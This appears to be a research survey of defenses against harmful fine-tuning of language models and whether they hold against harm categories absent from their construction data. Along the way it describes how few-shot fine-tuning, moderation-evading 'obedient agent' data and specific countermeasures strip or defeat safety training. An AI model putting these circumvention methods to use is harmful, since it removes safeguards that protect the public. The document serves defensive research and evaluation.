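# Whether defenses against harmful fine-tuning transfer to kinds of harm they were not built from

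## What the defenses do and what transfer means

Harmful fine-tuning is further training of a released or hosted language model on data that makes it comply with harmful requests or gain a harmful skill. A learning-suppression defense is a change to a model, or to its training process, meant to keep that training from taking effect. Defenders usually build such a defense from examples of harm. They collect questions about, say, weapons or fraud, together with compliant answers, and alter the model so that training on such pairs has little effect. A defense transfers if it still works when an attacker trains on a different kind of harm. Transfer matters to anyone who would rely on such a defense to release a model, because nobody can collect examples of every harm in advance.

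### How a few examples undo refusals

In routine fine-tuning, a developer takes a model already trained on a very large body of text, shows it pairs of prompts and desired answers, and adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) in small steps until those answers become more probable. In symbols, the developer looks for a change Δθ to the weights θ that minimizes −Σ log p(aᵢ | uᵢ; θ + Δθ), where uᵢ is a prompt and aᵢ is the desired answer. Refusal training uses the same method, with refusals as the desired answers to harmful requests. It is often combined with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers guide the training. The formula applies whatever the answers contain, so an attacker can replace the refusals with compliant answers and fine-tune the model again.

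Harmful fine-tuning needs very little data. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful question-answer pairs for less than $0.20. A GPT-4 judge gave the worst rating to 1.8% of the model's answers to 330 harmful prompts before the attack and to 88.8% afterwards. For Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, the rate rose from 0.3% to 50% after training on ten examples, which took five steps, and to 80.3% after training on fifty. More recent models show the same weakness. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), three models tested on code generation reached attack success rates of about 97 to 98% after training on 300 harmful pairs.

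The 330 prompts covered 11 categories of prohibited use and did not overlap with the training examples, so the attack itself generalizes: a few examples weaken refusals broadly. One explanation is that refusal training leaves a model's harmful knowledge in place and adds only a tendency to refuse. The experiments on code generation fit this explanation, because simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activations could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly after the attack. The models had kept the information but stopped refusing. This is unlocking, as opposed to acquisition, where fine-tuning teaches a model a skill or fact it lacked.

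Attack data can look harmless. Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples in which the model takes on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent" and fulfils innocent requests. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them, yet fine-tuning on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate to 87.3%. Such data are a problem for a defense built from labeled harms because they fit none of the labels.

### Open weights and hosted services

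What a defender can do about all this depends on who runs the fine-tuning.

With open weights, anyone can download the model and train it on their own hardware. The attacker chooses the data, the learning rate and the number of steps, and can try again after a failure. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that defenses that act during or after fine-tuning need control the developer no longer has, so only a defense already inside the weights survives the release. The paper reports a search over attack settings for 21 open-weight models, five of which carried published defenses. It counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test by at most 10%. In the worst case, all 21 models scored above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

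In a hosted fine-tuning service, the customer uploads a dataset, the provider trains the model on its own systems, and the customer can use the result but never gets the weights. The provider can intervene at several points. Microsoft, for example, fails a training job when its screening finds harmful content above a set severity, and tests the finished model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. A provider can also change the training itself. *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which the provider first trains extra weights on 100 harmful samples, attaches them to the model while it trains on the customer's data, and then removes them. This method depends on the provider running the training, because an attacker training a downloaded copy of the model would leave the extra weights off.

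According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed its hosted self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on May 7, 2026, and existing customers can start no new jobs from January 6, 2027. A release can also fall between hosted and open-weight access. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) considers open-weight models in which the provider freezes or encrypts a small safety-critical part. Its threat model excludes attackers who delete or replace that part, on the grounds that this takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning.

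Defenses that act before release make sense both for models fine-tuned through a provider's service and for models with open weights, and *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) evaluates its defense in both settings. Transfer matters more for open weights, though. If a defense misses an unfamiliar harm, a provider may still catch it in the uploaded data or in the finished model, while a publisher of open weights has no later opportunity to catch it.

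### Three datasets, often from one source

Any test of such a defense involves three sets of harmful material. The defender builds the defense from the construction data. The attacker, or a researcher acting as one, then fine-tunes the defended model on the attack data. The evaluation prompts are requests given to the model afterwards to measure how harmful it has become. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) uses typical proportions, with 1,000 harmful samples for the defense, 500 for the attack and ten evaluation prompts.

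In their survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) ask that the three sets contain different samples, and remark that a defense means nothing if the defender already knows the attack data. This is a minimum requirement, because different samples can still be very similar.

A defense transfers if it holds against attack data that differs in kind from the data used to build it, but the choice of evaluation prompts can obscure whether it does. Suppose a defender leaves out animal abuse, and the attacker trains only on that. Small attacks weaken refusals generally, so the damage may show up in answers about fraud, which a test limited to animal abuse would miss. An average over all subjects can hide a failure confined to one.

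Most studies draw some or all of this material from BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers that Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, published for safety research. The smaller release has 30,207 question-answer pairs on 7,774 different prompts. The larger has 333,963 annotations of 99,734 different pairs. Somewhat more than half carry the label "unsafe". Crowdworkers also sorted each pair into 14 categories of harm:

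- hate speech and offensive language
- discrimination, stereotypes and injustice
- violence, incitement, and aiding and abetting
- financial crime, property crime and theft
- privacy violation
- drug abuse, weapons and banned substances
- non-violent unethical behavior
- sexually explicit and adult content
- controversial topics and politics
- misinformation about ethics, laws and safety
- terrorism and organized crime
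- self-harm
- animal abuse
- child abuse

These labels make it easy to leave one kind of harm out of the construction data and then attack with it, but one pair can carry several labels. Ji and colleagues report a correlation of 0.408 between the discrimination and hate speech labels, so a defender who removes every pair marked as hate speech may still keep a good deal of closely related text labeled as discrimination. Animal abuse is easier to separate, at least from misinformation, with which it showed no correlation.

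The prompts in BeaverTails come from existing red-teaming sets, which are questions people wrote to provoke a model into bad behavior, and average about 14 words. One model, Alpaca-7B, generated the answers, which average about 61 words. A category withheld from BeaverTails is therefore new to a defense only in topic, since its length, tone and format are familiar. If the defense works on that category, the familiar style may be part of the reason.

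### Four conditions for a defense

The field's usual definition of success comes from *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024), which calls a model immunized if it meets four conditions.

To define resistance, the defender picks a measure of harmfulness f and a highest acceptable value φ. Under strong resistance, the model's harmfulness never exceeds φ, however long the attacker trains it. Weak resistance requires only that exceeding φ take more training steps than the attacker can run.

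Stability means the defended model performs about as well on harmless tasks as the original did. Without this condition, a defense that made the model useless could count as successful.

Generalization is the condition at issue here. The defender will not have the attacker's samples, so Rosati and colleagues take two disjoint subsets, D and D′, of all the data that the defender counts as harmful. The defender builds the defended model M* from D alone, and M* must then resist an attack that uses D′. Combined with weak resistance and an attack budget of T training steps, the condition reads:

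f(M*ₜ, D′) ≤ φ for every t ≤ T, where D ∩ D′ = ∅ and M* depends only on D.

Here M*ₜ is the defended model after t steps of training on D′.

Trainability, which they treat as optional, means that the defended model can still learn harmless tasks at about the normal speed. They include it partly because well-meaning users will work on removing a defense that blocks ordinary customization.

The formula for generalization requires only that D and D′ share no samples. It does not specify how different they must be, so a random split of one dataset satisfies it. Rosati and colleagues recognized this and distinguished in-domain from cross-domain generalization. In-domain generalization uses two subsets from the same domain, such as non-overlapping samples of toxic text. Cross-domain generalization uses different domains, as when a defense built on toxic text has to withstand an attack that uses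 harmful question answering. They said that how much generalization one can realistically expect across domains is an open question.

In their follow-up paper, *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) present RepNoise, a defense that scrambles a model's internal representations of harmful text. They report that it generalizes to subsets of harm unseen during the defense, but only if these come from the same distribution as the attack set. The claim does not cover harm from other distributions.

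### Levels of distance

A two-domain scale is too coarse for the evidence that has accumulated since. Even a withheld BeaverTails category is hard to place on it, because *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* discusses this case under cross-domain generalization but describes it as defense across sub-domains of a single domain. A scale with six levels separates the cases better.

| Distance | How the attack data differ from the construction data | Illustration |
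|---|---|---|
| Unseen samples | Other examples of the same harms from the same dataset | Random halves of BeaverTails |
| Withheld category | Another labeled harm from the same dataset | Everything except animal abuse for the defense, animal abuse for the attack |
| Another dataset | Another source, and often another style or format, for the same task | BeaverTails for the defense, a different set of harmful questions for the attack |
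| Another task or trait | Another kind of behavior | Harmful answers for the defense, toxic continuations of text for the attack |
| New capability | A skill or fact that the model does not yet have | Refusals to answer for the defense, specialist technical training for the attack |
| Combination of harms | Several kinds of harm together, some covered and some not | Fraud for the defense, fraud mixed with malware for the attack |

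The order is a rough guide, since no study measures all six on a common scale. A mixture may well be easier to resist than a new capability if the covered part dominates it. The names also don't guarantee that the test data differ much from the data used to build the defense. In the smaller BeaverTails release, about three quarters of the prompts have three different answers, so two sets of "unseen" pairs can share questions unless the researcher splits by prompt. Different datasets can overlap too. Qi and colleagues took the harmful examples for their ten-example attack from Anthropic's red-teaming data, and Ji and colleagues took BeaverTails prompts from the same collection. A defense built on one and attacked with the other might therefore face some of the same questions.

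### The suppression share

To compare results across these distances one needs a number that allows for the strength of each attack. A defended model that ends at a harmfulness of 0.3 has done well if the same attack takes an undefended model to 0.8, and has done nothing if the undefended model also ends at 0.3. The suppression share is the part of the attack's effect that the defense prevents:

S = 1 − (d − p)/(u − p)

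Here p is the undefended model's score before the attack, u its score after the attack, and d the defended model's score after the same attack. S is 1 if the defense prevents all of the attack's effect, 0 if it prevents none, and negative if the attack works better with the defense than without it.

In an invented example, a model scores p = 0.10 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on violence, a category in the construction data, takes the undefended model to 0.70 and the defended one to 0.25, so S = 1 − 0.15/0.60 = 0.75. Fine-tuning on animal abuse, which the defender withheld, takes the undefended model to 0.50 and the defended one to 0.40, so S = 1 − 0.30/0.40 = 0.25. The defense prevented three quarters of the rise in p from the first attack but only one quarter from the second, so most of its effect did not transfer. Comparing only the defended model's final scores, 0.25 and 0.40, can make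 this difference look modest.

The share S varies widely across published results. In the main experiment of Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, an attack with 10,000 BeaverTails samples at the lowest of three learning rates raised the harmfulness score of Llama-2-7b-chat from 0.05 to 0.74. With RepNoise the model ended at 0.12, so S is 0.90. With Vaccine, a defense that trains the model to tolerate shifts in its internal representations, it ended at 0.73, so S is 0.01. Extra refusal training before a smaller attack of 1,000 samples left the model more harmful than having no defense. It ended at 0.75, compared with 0.47 for the undefended model, so S is −0.67.

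*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends setting the threshold φ at the original model's harmfulness before any attack. This amounts to requiring S ≥ 1, so even a share of 0.90 falls short. The paper also mentions a laxer standard, S > 0, which requires only that the defended model end up less harmful than the undefended one. Rosati and colleagues do not count that as an actual defense.

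Because S is a ratio of differences, it does not depend on whether a scale runs from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 5. Different kinds of score can also give the same S. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 safety examples into an attack with 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's average rating fell from 4.82 to 2.00 and the proportion of worst-rated answers fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. Both give S = 0.76. This agreement is partly luck, since the proportion of answers above a cutoff can change a lot while the average barely changes.

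S is most misleading when u is close to p, because the denominator is then small and noise in any of the scores changes the result a lot. Some attacks are weak enough for this to happen. In *GradShield* (2026), attack success on an undefended model was 0.98 after training on one harmful dataset but only 0.16 after training on another. If attack success before training had been 0.05, a change of 0.01 in d would change S by about 0.01 in the first case and 0.09 in the second. With ten evaluation prompts, a single answer changes a success rate by 0.10.

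In an experiment on toxic text by Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, the weakest attack raised the undefended model's score from 0.24 to 0.40, while the model with RepNoise ended at 0.00. The formula gives S = 2.5, which makes no sense as a share. S is this high because the defended model ended less toxic than the original was before the attack, and the small denominator inflated the difference. The three scores are more informative here than the share.

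Attack strength also changes S, even when the attacks draw on the same dataset. In the BeaverTails experiment, Zhou and colleagues' removable weights prevented 95% of the effect of the mildest attack, but only 10% of the effect of an attack with ten times the samples and a higher learning rate. A drop in S between a covered and a withheld category is evidence about transfer only if both attacks had the same budget.

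Finally, errors in the harmfulness score carry over to S. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) warns that a text classifier can flag repetitive or broken text as harmful. If an attack reduces a model to gibberish, such a classifier can make the defense look worse than it is, because the model no longer gives useful help to anyone. A judge that checks for usable instructions would rate the same output as harmless and make the defense look excellent, even if a milder attack would have left the model both capable and compliant. A suppression share should therefore be reported with a measure of the attacked model's general ability.

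## What each defense takes from its construction data

How well a defense suppresses an unfamiliar harm depends on what the defender computed from the familiar ones. Most of the defenses interfere with the basic training step, which lowers the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the desired answer. The gradient g is the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, Δθ = −ηg, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. A defender can try to make the gradient on harmful data nearly zero, or arrange the weights so that training on that data makes no progress or ruins the model. Harmless training must still work, so the defender needs a way to distinguish it from harmful training, and nearly all the methods use a sample of harmful text to do this.

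### Security vectors

*Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models* gives the name "security vectors" to its removable weights, which form an adapter, a small set of parameters separate from the model's own. The 100 samples behind them are the most harmful question-answer pairs in a collection of 38,961 from Anthropic's red-teaming work. At first the provider trains only the adapter, until the model with the adapter attached readily gives the harmful answers. A second stage trains both, with several adapter steps for every step of the model itself:

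min over θ of E[ min over θₛ of ℓ(θ, θₛ) ]

Here θₛ is the adapter's weights and ℓ is the loss on the harmful pairs. The second stage is meant to keep the adapter fitting the harmful answers as training on a customer's data changes the model's own weights.

The adapter stays frozen during the customer's fine-tuning. If the customer's data contains harmful answers, the adapter already makes them probable, so the model has little left to learn from them. For example, suppose the model gives a target token (a word or piece of a word) probability p. The loss is −ln p, and its gradient with respect to the token's raw score is p − 1. At p = 0.01, the loss is 4.6 and the gradient is −0.99. At p = 0.99, the loss is about 0.01 and the gradient is −0.01. When the adapter is removed after fine-tuning, the model refuses as before.

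This design should protect against any harm that the adapter already makes the model produce. If 100 examples weaken refusals on all subjects, as Qi and colleagues' small attacks suggest, an adapter trained on 100 examples should protect against unlocking even on subjects far from its own. It probably won't protect against acquisition, because an adapter can't supply facts that neither it nor the model contains, so the loss on those facts stays high and the model learns them. In an experiment meant to show that harmless learning survives, the model learned invented profiles of 100 fictional people about as well with security vectors as without them. It would presumably learn new harmful facts just as easily.

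Two later methods, inoculation adapters and preventative steering, use the same principle. An inoculation adapter supplies the unwanted trait during training and is removed afterwards. Preventative steering instead adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, and stops when training ends.

### RepNoise

Security vectors leave the model's harmful knowledge intact. Rosati and colleagues' defense, RepNoise, scrambles internal representations to try to make that knowledge hard to use again. It was built from 10,000 harmful questions from BeaverTails, each with a harmful answer and a safe one. Llama-2-7b-chat wrote the safe answers, and a classifier confirmed that they were safe.

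A simpler defense is gradient ascent, which raises the model's loss on harmful answers, combined with a second term that keeps its loss on harmless text low. Rosati and colleagues tried this and found it weak. An attack with 1,000 samples at the lowest learning rate brought the model's harmfulness to 0.26, compared with 0.47 without a defense. With 10,000 samples, it reached 0.70, compared with 0.74. They explain that ascent mostly changes the last layers, while the earlier layers still carry all the information needed to produce the harmful answer, so the attacker only has to repair the last layers.

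They put this in terms of mutual information, I(A;B), which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let X be the input text, Z the activations inside the model and Y the output. Since the output depends on the input only through the activations, I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Z). If the activations retained nothing about a harmful text, no later layer could continue it properly. So RepNoise pushes the activations on harmful text toward random noise in every layer. The loss, in the form that the paper's algorithm uses, is

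ℓ = ℓ_stability + β · mean(ℓ_noise) − α · log mean(ℓ_ascent)

where both means run over the layers. The stability term is the ordinary loss on the safe answers. The noise term measures the distance between a batch of harmful activations and a batch of random draws from a normal distribution, using maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the similarities within each batch with the similarities between the two. The ascent term is the loss on harmful answers, and the minus sign means that training raises it. The logarithm keeps this term from swamping the others. Rosati and colleagues set α = 1 and β = 0.001 for question answering. Anyone who reimplements the method should know that the paper's summary equation has the two letters the other way round.

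The pairs matter because RepNoise uses them for masking. A harmful answer and its safe counterpart follow the same question, so the two texts share many tokens. Without a mask, the defense would scramble the representation of the question while also training the model to answer it safely. RepNoise therefore applies noise and gradient ascent only where the harmful text differs from the safe one. This scrambles the representation of harmful answers in the wording and style of those in the sample.

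The layer-wise terms are meant to give the defense depth. For the ascent term, the defender applies the model's output stage to each layer's activations to get a prediction, then raises each prediction's loss. For the noise term, the defender uses each layer's own contribution before the model adds it to the running total from earlier layers, because neighboring layers look much alike after the addition. Rosati and colleagues tested whether depth was needed by freezing parts of the model while building the defense. An attack with 10,000 samples reached only 0.13 with the upper layers (20 to 31) frozen, about the same as with nothing frozen. It reached 0.55 with layers 10 to 20 frozen, and 0.73 with the first ten frozen, which left the defense useless.

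The loss pushes the activations that the sampled answers produce toward noise, and the stability term keeps the model's other behavior stable. Because the loss contains no general description of harm, one would expect protection against an unseen harm whose answers run through the same representations, but little against an attack in a different style or format. The suppression share of 0.90 in the main BeaverTails experiment doesn't test this, because the defender built RepNoise from the same samples that the attacker later used.

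### TAR

RepNoise changes the model in a way that is meant to make a later attack fail. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) includes the attack in the training procedure. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) uses TAR to keep a model from giving out expert knowledge related to weapons and to keep it from complying with harmful requests.

For weapons knowledge the work starts with an ordinary safeguard, which moves the model's activations on hazardous text toward fixed random vectors, one for each token. Fine-tuning removes this safeguard easily when it stands alone. The second phase makes it resistant by repeating the following steps 750 times:

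1. Starting from the current weights θ, fine-tune the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At intervals along the way, measure a resistance loss on a separate batch of hazardous text that the simulated attacker did not train on, and compute its gradient.
3. Go back to θ and apply the average of these gradients there, together with the gradient of a term that preserves the model's behavior on harmless text.

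In symbols, the defender minimizes

λ₁ · E[ ℓ_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · ℓ_retain(θ)

where the average runs over a set of simulated attacks. Exact differentiation through 64 training steps would be far too expensive. TAR treats the attack as a fixed displacement δ, so that attack(θ) = θ + δ, and applies the gradient computed at θ + δ directly to θ.

For the resistance loss, Tamirisa and colleagues had more success with entropy than with the attacker's own loss. When they trained the model to make the attacker's loss as high as possible, that loss rose sharply during the first few simulated steps and then fell again, so the attacker was delayed only briefly. Entropy is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary, so a model that still has high entropy after an attack has not learned to predict the hazardous text. Training on entropy eventually held the attacker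 back along the whole simulated path. In one real attack of 1,000 steps, far longer than the simulated ones, the attacker's loss never fell below 7. For harmful requests, the resistance loss is instead a preference loss, which is low if the attacked model still favors refusals over harmful answers.

TAR uses harmful data both to train simulated attackers and to measure how well the model resists them. For biosecurity, the attackers trained on cell biology passages from a large public text collection and on a synthetic biology dataset. For cybersecurity, they trained on some 18,000 write-ups from hacking competitions, and for chemistry, on a private collection. Tamirisa and colleagues split each collection 80 to 20 between the two uses. The objective therefore rewards resistance that carries over from one set of passages to another, which is more than most of these defenses build in, but both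 sets come from the same source. The researchers also trained a separate defense for each field, and nothing in the procedure suggests that the biology version would resist harmful fine-tuning on chemistry.

TAR depends on the kinds of attack in its simulations as well as their subject. The simulations for an early biosecurity version did not include attacks that alternate between training on harmless and hazardous text. Under such an attack, the model recovered to 63.9% accuracy on multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, where guessing gives 25% and the undefended model scores 70.5%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a short version of the attack to the simulations, that figure dropped to 24.7%, and the average over all 28 test attacks dropped from 50.2% to 31.3%. The broad improvement is encouraging, but it also means that omitting one type of attack had left a large gap. Attacks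 that trained only a small adapter, which no simulation included, still broke the final version.

TAR's protection against an unseen harm therefore depends on whether training on that harm moves the weights in roughly the way the simulated attacks did. If it does, the attacker's loss should plateau at the same high level. An attack that moves the weights elsewhere goes through a region the defender never tested. The retain term may also leave an attacker something to build on, because it deliberately keeps the model good at harmless text, which in the biosecurity version includes other biology. Even with this term, accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 67.3% to 54.9%.

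### SEAM and CTRAP

With TAR, an attacker who fails still has a working model and can try again with other settings. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces SEAM, a method that is meant to make harmful training ruin the model. SEAM uses 4,000 harmful pairs from BeaverTails, refusals that GPT-4o wrote for the same prompts, and 4,000 harmless pairs from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers.

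Let gₐ be the gradient on the harmful pairs and g_b the gradient on the harmless ones. An attacker's step −ηgₐ changes the harmless loss by about −η(gₐ · g_b). If the two gradients point in opposite directions their product is negative, so the harmless loss goes up, and each step toward harm makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM trains the model to have this property, with the loss

ℓ = ℓ_unlearn + α · ℓ_refuse + β · cos(gₐ, g_b)

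The last term is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is −1 when they are exactly opposed. The unlearning term raises the harmful loss through layer-wise ascent, as in RepNoise, so that the attacker needs more steps and does more damage on the way. The refusal term trains the model on GPT-4o's refusals. Wang and colleagues found that training on these refusals also preserved general ability better than training on harmless text. They used α = 1 and β = 0.01.

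Minimizing a cosine between gradients requires knowing how the gradients themselves change as the weights change. For a model with billions of weights, the full matrix of these second derivatives, the Hessian, is out of reach. SEAM estimates what it needs from differences. With ḡₐ and ḡ_b for the gradients scaled to length 1, and c for their cosine, the estimate is

(1/ε) · { [g_b(θ + ε(ḡₐ − cḡ_b)) − g_b(θ)] / ‖g_b‖ + [gₐ(θ + ε(ḡ_b − cḡₐ)) − gₐ(θ)] / ‖gₐ‖ }

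The defender shifts the weights by a small amount ε, recomputes each gradient and measures how much it has changed. The error shrinks in proportion to ε, but a very small ε causes rounding problems. Wang and colleagues used ε = 0.001.

SEAM mainly takes one direction from its sample, that of the harmful gradient gₐ, and geometry gives a rough idea of how well this protects against other harms. Suppose the defender has reached a cosine c of −0.8 between gₐ and g_b, and an attacker trains on a new harm whose gradient has a cosine of 0.5 with gₐ. The cosine between the new gradient and g_b could then lie anywhere from −0.92 to +0.12, so the training will probably damage the model but might not. Damage is certain only if the new gradient has a cosine above √(1 − c²) with gₐ, which is 0.6 in this example. Below that, the outcome depends on the part of the new gradient perpendicular to gₐ, which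 SEAM does not control. This holds only near the released weights, because the gradients change direction as the attack proceeds.

*CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated attack to a similar end. They argue that when methods such as RepNoise selectively remove harmful knowledge, a capable model can relearn it because it keeps its general ability to learn. They used 500 harmful samples to attack Llama-2-7b models carrying two defenses of this kind. The harmful loss began higher than on an undefended model but had fallen to the undefended model's level after about 400 steps. CTRAP is therefore designed to remove the general ability whenever someone trains the model toward harm.

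CTRAP defines collapse as predicting one fixed token e, for instance the word "error", whatever the text so far. The collapse loss is the average of −log p(e | text so far) over ordinary dialogue, so it is low when the model has collapsed. The full objective is

ℓ(θ; alignment data) + λ · ℓ_collapse(θ − α∇ℓ(θ; harmful data); general data)

The first term keeps the released model safe and useful. The second trains the model to be already close to collapse after a single step in the harmful direction. Yi and colleagues set both α and λ to 0.1, and computed the step from 5,000 harmful samples and the collapse loss from 5,000 ordinary conversations. The paper describes the collapse loss as rising during an attack, but the equation implies that it should fall as the trap takes effect.

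The trap lies one step away from the released weights, in the direction that the 5,000 samples determine. Training on an unseen harm triggers it if the steps lead to the same place. An attacker may miss it if their gradient points well away from that direction or their steps differ greatly in length from the simulated one, though the collapse could spread over a wider region than the objective specifies. Too broad a trap would also be a problem for SEAM and CTRAP, because if it covered every unfamiliar direction, ordinary customers would ruin their models too.

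### The null-space gate

*Gradient Immunity*, from August 2026, leaves the model's existing weights unchanged and adds a component after the last layer that blocks harmful gradients during backpropagation. The construction data are only 100 harmful question-answer pairs. The defender runs them through the model, records the hidden states (the lists of numbers that the last layer outputs), and looks for directions perpendicular to all of these states. If the columns of V are such directions, then hV = 0 for every recorded state h. The set of all such directions is the null space that gives the method its name.

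The defender computes a fixed matrix W = VVᵀ and inserts a layer that turns the state h into (hWhᵀ)h. Since hWhᵀ is a single number, the layer only stretches or shrinks the state. Every term in the layer's gradient contains hW, which is zero for the recorded harmful states, so no gradient reaches the earlier layers. A second component divides the rescaled state y by the cube root of yWyᵀ, which restores h and leaves the model's answers unchanged.

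In practice, the defender writes an explicit rule into the training computation. The rule computes r = ‖hW‖/‖h‖ for each hidden state h and blocks the gradient if r is at or below a threshold τ. This rule is needed because, by the chain rule, a layer followed by its exact inverse would pass gradients through unchanged, and because the hidden state of a new text is almost never exactly perpendicular to V.

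Suppose hidden states had only three numbers, and the harmful sample produced the states (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The only direction perpendicular to both is (0, 0, 1), and r is the share of a state's length that points along it. A new state (0.8, 0.5, 0.1) has r = 0.11, and (0.5, 0.1, 0.8) has r = 0.84. With τ = 0.2, the rule blocks the first and allows the second. The rule therefore covers an unseen harm if its states lie mostly within the space that the sampled states span.

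The example also shows why the defender can't simply add more kinds of harm. A third harmful state pointing out of the plane would leave no direction perpendicular to all three. Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, but *Gradient Immunity* acknowledges that the null space still tends to disappear as harmful samples accumulate, and it uses an approximate null space instead. The threshold also blocks some harmless samples. *Gradient Immunity* sets it at the highest r among the harmful reference samples, which blocks all of those by definition. With BeaverTails, this let through only 79% of harmless samples for a Qwen model with 14 billion weights and 69% for a Llama model with 8 billion.

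The paper limits its claim to harm from the same distribution as the construction data. It reports that harmful BeaverTails samples left out of the null-space computation still tended to have lower r than harmless ones. It also states that small changes in text format can defeat the null space. In the main attacks, the defender had already used the attacker's examples to build W or to set the threshold, so the unchanged attack success rates are not evidence of transfer.

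A mixture of harms could be especially difficult for this defense. The added component is fixed, but the layers before it, which produce the hidden states, remain trainable. If some uncovered harmful samples get past the gate, they change those layers. This also shifts the hidden states of covered samples, some of which may eventually pass the threshold. *Gradient Immunity* describes this gradual deformation as its main vulnerability.

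### Curvature

The remaining family tries to make harmful training slow. The theory comes from numerical optimization and concerns curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move. In a direction with curvature σ, a learning rate above 2/σ makes each step overshoot so far that the loss grows, so high curvature limits the learning rate.

Suppose a loss has only two directions, one with curvature 10,000 and one with curvature 1. The steep direction requires a learning rate below 0.0002. At a rate of 0.0001, each step removes a ten-thousandth of the remaining error in the flat direction, so halving that error takes about 6,900 steps. Without the steep direction, one step would be enough. The ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature is the condition number κ, and a loss with a large κ is called ill-conditioned. If a defender could make the harmful loss ill-conditioned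 without changing the harmless loss, attackers would need far more steps than ordinary customers.

In February 2026 *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* examined how much protection a defense can get from curvature. It proves that the largest curvature of the loss has a lower bound that grows with the singular values of the model's weight matrices. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches its input along its main directions. The paper's method, SpecDef, picks a few layers, multiplies the largest singular values in each by a large number, and inserts an extra layer that cancels the change. The model computes the same function as before, but the loss has very high curvature when anyone trains it. On Llama-3.1-8B, SpecDef altered the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers.

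SpecDef uses no harmful data, so there is no sample for an attack to differ from and the transfer problem does not arise. The strength it needs, set by a multiplier, still varied between attacks. With a multiplier of 2,500, the model broke down in every attempt to reteach it the hazardous biology it had unlearned, at all five learning rates tested. For harmful fine-tuning on BeaverTails, only the largest multiplier tested, one million, had the same effect. SpecDef also slows harmless fine-tuning, so it does not meet the trainability condition. Every other defense here needs construction data because it tries to block only harmful fine-tuning.

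The protection is also weak against an informed attacker. The simplest countermeasure is to multiply the inserted layer and its neighbor together, which restores the original matrix. The paper concedes this and doesn't try to hide the change, because it proves a more general result. If the largest singular value is M and the model has n layers, an attacker can reduce that value to M^(1/k) by splitting each layer into k. This adds at most (k − 1)n linear layers, so the model grows in proportion to k. For example, if M is one million and k is 3, the largest singular value falls to 100.

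A second theorem states that, under fairly standard assumptions about the network, changing the weight matrices is the only way to raise the curvature without limit. The paper concludes that any defense that works by lengthening harmful training is open to this attack, but that such defenses can still be useful against accidental misuse, where nobody is trying to undo them. It is less clear whether the argument applies to defenses like SEAM, which aim to spoil the result of training and not merely delay it.

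The plateau argument, which Nguyen and colleagues published in November 2026, attacks the theory from another side. Earlier work had relied on a classical result for gradient descent:

‖θₜ − θ*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ ‖θ₀ − θ*‖²

Here θ* is the attacker's goal and t the number of steps. With a large κ the right-hand side shrinks very slowly. But it is only an upper limit on the remaining distance, and the actual distance can shrink much faster. A defender needs a lower limit. Nguyen and colleagues derive one, which for small learning rates reads

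Lₜ₊₁ − L* ≥ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ⁺¹ (L₀ − L*) − (η/2)(1 − ησ_min/2) · Σᵢ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ⁻ⁱ ‖gᵢ‖²

L is the harmful loss, L* its lowest value, σ_min the smallest curvature and gᵢ the gradient at step i. The first term on the right is the part of the original gap that a large κ preserves. The second term reduces it by an amount that depends on the size of the gradients at each step. If the gradients are large, the bound guarantees nothing, however large κ is. The defender therefore needs both ill-conditioned curvature and a plateau, a region around the released weights where the harmful loss is nearly flat.

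BECON uses batches of harmful data to target both the plateau and the condition number. For the plateau, it moves the weights a short distance ρ along the harmful gradient g and measures how much the harmful loss drops. The drop is approximately ρ‖g‖, so training the model to make it small also makes the gradient small. BECON gives more weight to the samples whose loss changes most, so that a small average change doesn't mask a few large ones. For the condition number, it divides a harmful batch into smaller groups and computes a gradient for each. It then reduces the smallest of these gradients and enlarges the largest, using them as easily computed proxies for the smallest and largest curvature. The two goals seem to conflict somewhat, since the first calls for small gradients throughout and the second for at least one large gradient.

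The bounds behind the plateau argument assume that the loss curves upward in every direction, which is not true of a language model's loss. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* also warns that a flat landscape is easy to cross, because low curvature permits a high learning rate. One could reply that BECON also raises curvature, which should keep the learning rate down. The argument also conflicts with the derivation behind RepNoise, in which large harmful gradients hinder the attacker, whereas in Nguyen and colleagues' bounds they help. The two rely on different, heavily simplified models of training, so neither settles the question.

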